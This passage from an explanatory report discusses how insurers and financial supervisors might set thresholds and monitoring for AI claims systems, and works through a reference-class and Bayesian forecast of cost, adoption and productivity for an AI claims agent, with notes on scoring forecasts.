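
Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, before companies deploy them widely. They say help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but governments have to prepare that help beforehand because retraining programmes and changes to unemployment insurance take years.

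They are wary of triggers for automatic responses. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without causing dramatic changes in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI crosses them. Insurers have an easier job than governments here because they can count claims without debating what intelligence is.

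### Passing a threshold with easy cases

A system can reach a threshold on cases that are much easier than those it will handle later. Suppose the claims system's first 500 payments include 490 simple claims, such as broken windows, and 10 disputed ones. If it gets 99% of the simple claims and 70% of the disputed ones right, its overall accuracy is 98.4%. The insurer then relaxes its checks and sends the system all its claims, a fifth of which are disputed. Accuracy falls to 93.2% and the error rate rises from 1.6% to 6.8%, although the system hasn't changed.

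This can happen without anyone cheating. A sensible manager starts with simple claims, and the customers who try a new service first may have simple problems. But a vendor that earns more once the checks end has a reason to encourage this.

The insurer can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each type of claim, so that 500 broken-window claims don't count as evidence that the model can handle disputed fires. Reviewers should check a random sample of claims, and the count should restart when the supplier replaces the model. These rules would make the project slower and more expensive. Rare types of claim might never reach their threshold, and a person should keep approving those.

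Evidence about accuracy can also miss the harm altogether. Horizon could have passed a test on thousands of ordinary transactions, and the test would not have shown how the Post Office would treat a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall. An insurer should therefore also set rules for handling complaints, such as requiring that someone who didn't approve the original refusal review every appeal.

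### What financial supervisors can see

Financial supervisors need to know how fast AI is spreading across the companies they regulate. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, found in their 2024 survey that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Among insurers, the share was 95%.

A supervisor who tracked only the share of insurers using AI would soon learn little more from it, because it can't rise much further even if every insurer goes from three AI uses to three hundred. The survey's questions about the number and importance of uses are more helpful, but the firms judged importance themselves. The surveys are also two years apart, so if uses double every six months, there will be 16 times as many by the next one.

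The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported similar difficulties in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). Most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, and firms and countries lacked a shared definition of AI, which made their answers hard to compare. The Board was particularly concerned about firms' dependence on a few outside suppliers. If ten insurers rent the same model and it begins to misread a common type of claim, all ten could make the same mistake in the same week, and each insurer's records would show only its own errors.

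Supervisors could avoid the two-year gap by tying reports to volume. An insurer might have to report when an AI system has proposed 10,000 payments, and again at 100,000, giving the share that staff overturned and the share of refusals that customers successfully appealed. Fast adopters would then report more often than slow ones, and no one would have to predict which insurers would adopt fast. These reports would still miss unapproved use, since the insurer can't count payments that a handler worked out with a chatbot on a personal phone.

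## A worked forecast from several reference classes

The insurer's directors are ready to vote on the claims project. The plan is now for an AI agent that reads household claims, checks them against the policy and pays the simple ones without waiting for a handler. It has a budget of $1 million for building and connecting the agent, and routine use should begin nine months after approval. The directors want three probabilities from the manager, who words the questions so that somebody else could check the answers later:

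1. If the insurer finishes the system, will it have cost more than $2 million to deliver?
2. Will the agent be in routine use on household claims 12 months after approval?
3. Will each handler be settling at least 5% more claims 24 months after approval than in the year before it?

### A class for each question

For the cost question, the Oxford record of completed IT projects does well on most of the five tests. It measures the same outcome for the same unit, its projects involved similar integration work, and its base rate showed no trend over 12 years. But it leaves out abandoned projects, so the question has to be conditional on the insurer finishing the system. About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their budgets.

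The Oxford researchers compared costs with the final business case, but the insurer has only a vendor's proposal, and earlier estimates tend to be less accurate. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), prepared by Oxford Global Projects, covers 5,303 IT projects. One in five cost at least 50% more than the final business case estimated, and one in five cost at least 111% more than the earliest outline estimated. The second figure would put the chance of doubling the budget just above 20%.

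The early-stage figure is less trustworthy. It is 61 percentage points above the final-stage figure, and the gap is exactly the same for roads, railways, buildings, trains, and bridges and tunnels, so Oxford Global Projects probably applied one general adjustment instead of measuring early estimates for IT. The manager forecasts 11% and reports 20% as an alternative.

Surveys of AI projects are a closer match for the production question, and they suggest that about half of projects reach production. But they count projects regardless of how long they took, and large firms often need nine months or more to get from pilot to full use. The manager assumes that half of the projects that reach production do so within a year of approval, which gives a starting estimate of 25%. The MIT NANDA funnel also gave 25%, but this is a coincidence, because it counted firms whose tools had a marked effect.

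The department's schedule data show how rough that assumption is. A nine-month plan can overrun by a third and still meet a 12-month deadline. Among 1,318 IT projects worldwide, the median project finished on time and a fifth ran at least 58% late, so between 20% and 50% would have missed the insurer's deadline. Among the 36 British projects, the median project ran 51% late, so more than half would have missed it.

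The question about gains has the weakest reference class, because researchers and officials have concentrated on costs. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, notes that the British Treasury required reference class forecasting for costs, durations and benefits, but that the Department for Transport applied it only to costs. The department's 2020 update includes the financial benefits of 211 IT projects. The median project delivered what its sponsors had forecast, and one in five fell short by 85% or more. The update gives the average as 21% above forecast in one table and 21% below in another. Those 211 projects are only 4% of the number with cost data, and are probably the better-run ones.

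### Whether the method beats ordinary estimates

The directors might ask whether forecasts from past cases are more accurate than ordinary ones. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) count "a dozen independent evaluations" in favour of reference class forecasting. They name nine, three of which are by Jordy Batselier and his co-author. According to the Department for Transport's review of this literature, one of the others used a hypothetical bridge and another studied political forecasters.

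*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) is one of the stronger comparisons. It tested reference class forecasting on 56 construction projects against two other methods: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan many times with random costs and delays, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date from the work done so far. Reference class forecasting had the lowest average percentage error for both cost and time. The best class for forecasting costs contained only projects by the same company, which is a reason for the insurer to use its own record.

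Other tests found smaller gains. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which features make projects alike, then built classes from 52 projects. Matching projects on one feature improved cost forecasts by about 1 percentage point, and matching on five improved them by about 4. Even with only two values per feature, matching on five would split the 52 projects into 32 groups averaging fewer than two projects each, so some of that gain may be luck. Also allowing for the variance of past errors made the forecasts worse than the original ones, possibly because they became too pessimistic.

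The cleanest test is in *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs*, because Bayram and Al-Jibouri set up eight methods using 316 Turkish public buildings and tested them on 104 others. Reference class forecasting did best with the rough costs available before design, but regression and a simple neural network did better once designs existed. A study of 65 projects at one chemical company, which the department's review also covers, concluded that reference class forecasting suits only large, uniform projects. It may therefore not suit many AI pilots, which are often neither large nor uniform.

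The department then asked outside academics to check the 2020 update. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, agreed that the method is still the most suitable for early estimates. But they couldn't repeat the analysis because the data were confidential, and they asked for tests on projects that hadn't been used to build the classes. They also wanted evidence that a class of 20 to 30 projects is large enough, based on actual costs since 2004, when the department adopted the method. The existing guidance added 200% to early estimates for IT, while the new data supported 69%. The reviewers suspected that the 200% might never have been accurate.

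The Edinburgh tram cost more than its reference class forecast, which had given it an 80% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one project in five should exceed such a forecast. They are right, but this means critics need many projects to identify a bad forecaster. If 20 projects had budgets of this kind and the forecasts were sound, about four should overspend, and eight or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

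Almost all of this evidence comes from construction, so it supports starting from a class without showing how well AI classes work.

### Updating on the firm's own record

The insurer's records include 12 projects that automated some part of claims handling. Six reached routine use, and suppose that all six did so within a year of approval. The two oldest projects failed, so six of the last ten succeeded. The manager can combine this record with the 25% by treating the base rate as if it were a number of past cases:

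forecast = (W × base rate + successes) / (W + projects)

W is the weight of the class, measured in cases. With a weight of 10, the class contributes 2.5 successes in 10 cases, and the forecast is (2.5 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 42.5%. With a weight of 40, the class contributes 10 successes in 40 cases, and the forecast is (10 + 6) / (40 + 10) = 32%.

This method applies Bayes' rule to an unknown success rate, so it also gives a range for that rate. The 95% range is about 22% to 64% with a weight of 10 and about 20% to 45% with a weight of 40. Giving the reference class more weight makes the forecast look more precise, so a manager who picks 40 without a reason is claiming precision they can't justify.

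### What should set the weight

It's tempting to use the number of cases in the survey as the weight, but a survey of 3,000 firms can measure the average precisely and still be a poor guide to one insurer. The weight should depend on how much firms differ. If p is the average success rate and s is the standard deviation of firms' true rates, then:

W = p(1 − p) / s² − 1

If p is 25%, a standard deviation of 13 percentage points gives a weight of about 10, and a standard deviation of 7 points gives a weight of just under 40.

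The manager can roughly check the choice of weight against Deloitte's survey. With a weight of 10, about 14% of firms would have a true success rate above 40%, and with a weight of 40 only about 2% would. In the survey, a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, which fits the smaller weight better. The manager therefore uses 10, although Deloitte set no one-year deadline and a firm with few pilots can pass 40% by luck.

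Both the class and the firm's record become less useful when the technology changes every year. The Department for Transport updates its rail figures from time to time, partly because of the "ever changing business environment", according to its covering note. A forecaster can do something similar by giving older cases less weight. Suppose a case loses half its weight each year, the survey data are a year old, and the insurer ran two of its ten projects in each of the last five years. The class then counts as 5 projects with 1.25 successes. The firm's ten projects count as about 3.9, with 2.3 successes if the successes were spread evenly over the five years. The forecast is (1.25 + 2.3) / (5 + 3.9), or about 40%.

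The forecast is still close to 42.5%, but its 95% range has widened to about 13–72%. Fast change mainly makes the forecast less certain. It moves the forecast itself only if one set of cases is much older than the other, or if there is a separate reason to think newer systems do better.

How quickly to discount old cases depends on why they failed. *The Outside View's Domain*, an online dialogue, objects to generalising between processes with "different internal mechanisms" as if they were flips of the same coin. A 2019 project that failed because handlers refused to use it is still good evidence, unlike one that failed because its software couldn't read handwriting. The manager could count each of the four recent failures that a current model would have prevented as half a success. One such failure would raise the forecast from 42.5% to 45%. But the successes need the same scrutiny, because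 reviewing only the failures can only raise the forecast. Some successes may have depended on a manager who has left or a process that no longer exists.

### Weighting cases by similarity

The formula counts each of the ten projects equally, though some resemble the claims agent more than others. In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012, *Robust analogizing and the outside view*) found that a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In their study of film revenues, similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to the cases that people judge most similar, beat regression models.

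Lovallo described the film study in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. People saw a poster and a short description of a new film and rated its similarity to 40 others. The researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, and the average error was 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that his own average error was 100%, but his example was a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million. That is an error of 50% of the forecast, so the method's advantage may be smaller than it sounds.

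The insurer could use a simple version in which colleagues rate each of the ten projects from 0 to 10 for similarity to the claims agent. Suppose the six successes get 20 points in total, because most were simple form-filling tools, and the four failures get 30. The weighted success rate is then 20 / 50 = 40%, compared with 60% before weighting. If the manager treats this as four successes in ten, the forecast falls to 32.5% with a class weight of 10 and to 28% with a class weight of 40.

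The similarity ratings reintroduce judgement. Colleagues who know how the past projects ended may rate the failures as more similar to the new project because they already doubt it. People who have read only each project's original proposal could do the rating instead.

### Structured analogies for the question about gains

The manager has no good count of past cases for the measured gain, so has to ask people who have seen some. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposes a procedure for this. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are. The experts then note similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation.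 The administrator turns the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, so that the experts' hopes influence it less.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. The experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Those who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. They were more accurate than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts but less accurate in the nurses' dispute, where they were right 57% of the time, compared with 73% for unaided judgement. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were right.

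The experts weren't randomly assigned, and those who could think of no analogies went into the unaided group. This could have made the method look better by leaving it with the more knowledgeable experts, but the experts without analogies did slightly better than the rest of the unaided group. The larger problem for the insurer is that predicting how a strike ends is very different from predicting whether software saves time.

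Suppose five people who have run claims or document systems elsewhere name 15 that reached routine use, and six of these (40%) showed a gain of at least 5% after two years. The manager assumes that an agent not in use by month 12 won't show a gain by month 24, since new systems often get worse before they get better. The chance of a gain is then 42.5% × 40% = 17%.

Four in five of the IT projects in the department's benefit data delivered more than 15% of the promised benefits. Counting that as a gain gives a higher chance, 42.5% × 80% = 34%, but 15% of a promised benefit could easily be less than the 5% improvement the board wants.

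### How far the answer moves

The table shows the chance of routine use within 12 months for different choices of class and weight. The 50% starting rate is for a manager who thinks nearly all successful projects meet the deadline. For simplicity, every success in the firm's records counts as reaching routine use within a year.

| Firm's own record | 25% start, weight 10 | 25% start, weight 40 | 50% start, weight 10 | 50% start, weight 40 |
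|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning projects: 1 of 3 | 27% | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Last ten claims projects, weighted by similarity | 32.5% | 28% | 45% | 48% |
| All claims projects: 6 of 12 | 39% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| Last ten claims projects: 6 of 10 | 42.5% | 32% | 55% | 52% |
| All software projects: 45 of 60 | 68% | 55% | 71% | 65% |

The forecasts range from 26% to 71%. The last row is the hardest to defend, because most of those 60 projects did not automate any part of claims handling and probably failed for other reasons. Without it, the range is 26% to 55%. The manager should give the board that range along with the 42.5%, because the 95% range around a single forecast does not account for the chance that its reference class is wrong.

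The spread matters most when it crosses the directors' threshold for approval. If the project is worth approving at any chance of success above 20%, every choice of class leads to the same decision, and the directors can stop arguing about classes. If it needs a 40% chance, the decision depends on the class. The board could then pay for a three-month trial on old claims, which would provide better evidence than more argument.

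The rival estimates aren't independent, because four of the five rows share some of the same six successes. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, which is a reason not to average them into one number.

### Choosing the class before seeing the answer

An executive who wants the project could honestly quote 71% from the table, and an opponent 26%. A sponsor could also choose favourable figures from the Department for Transport's data. Four in five British IT projects overran their budgets by 30% or less, while four in five worldwide overran by 50% or less. But the median British project finished 51% late, and the median project worldwide finished on time. The sponsor could make both forecasts look better by using the British class for cost and the worldwide class for the schedule. The update tests whether British roads and railways differ from foreign ones but doesn't do the same for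 IT, and De Reyck and colleagues suggested adding that comparison.

Lovallo advises in the podcast that the whole team, including the most senior decision maker, should agree on the reference cases before anyone shows them the answer. But people at the insurer already know how many of its projects ended. The manager has dropped the two oldest claims projects, both failures, which raised the forecast from 39% to 42.5%. Their old technology may be a good reason to drop them, but a manager who knows the outcomes can't be sure it was the real reason.

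An internal auditor could write the rule instead, using only the project proposals. The rule would set the dates, the project type, the definition of routine use and the weight, and the directors would sign it before anyone counted the successes. It should also name the rival classes, so that nobody can add or remove one later.

A minimum size for the reference class also helps, because it stops a promoter from choosing three convenient cases. The department's consultants advise switching to international data when a British class has fewer than 20 projects. Even with 20 projects, the estimate is imprecise. If five succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 9% to 49%.

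The manager would file these forecasts with the rule:

| Question | Forecast | Rival classes |
|---|---|---|
| Costs more than $2 million, if finished | 11% | 20% |
| In routine use after 12 months | 42.5% | 26% to 55% |
| At least 5% more claims per handler after 24 months | 17% | 10% to 44% |

The range for the gain combines the lowest production forecast with the experts' 40% and the highest with the department's 80%.

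### Scoring the forecasts

Homes England, the British government's housing agency, allows reference class forecasts to replace its general allowances for optimism only "where forecast accuracy can be demonstrated". The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they actually believe.

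If the agent is in routine use after 12 months, the 42.5% forecast scores (1 − 0.425)² = 0.33. If it isn't, the score is 0.425² = 0.18. Neither result would show whether the forecast was good, because it gave both outcomes a substantial probability.

Scores become useful over many projects. Suppose the insurer forecasts ten similar AI projects and four reach routine use in time. A forecast of 42.5% for each project scores 0.241 on average, a forecast of 32% scores 0.246, and the all-software class's 68% scores 0.318. Ten projects are enough to cast serious doubt on the 68% forecast, but not to show which of the other two is better. If the true rate were 42.5%, the insurer would need about 350 projects before the gap between those two scores reached twice its standard error. No insurer will run that many, so an industry body that pools its members' forecasts and results would have to test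 the weight.

Someone other than the project's sponsor should keep the scores. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio head's next films and to charge only if the forecasts helped. The studio head didn't doubt the results, but he refused. He chose 12 films a year, expected to hold the job for only a few years, and told Lovallo he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.
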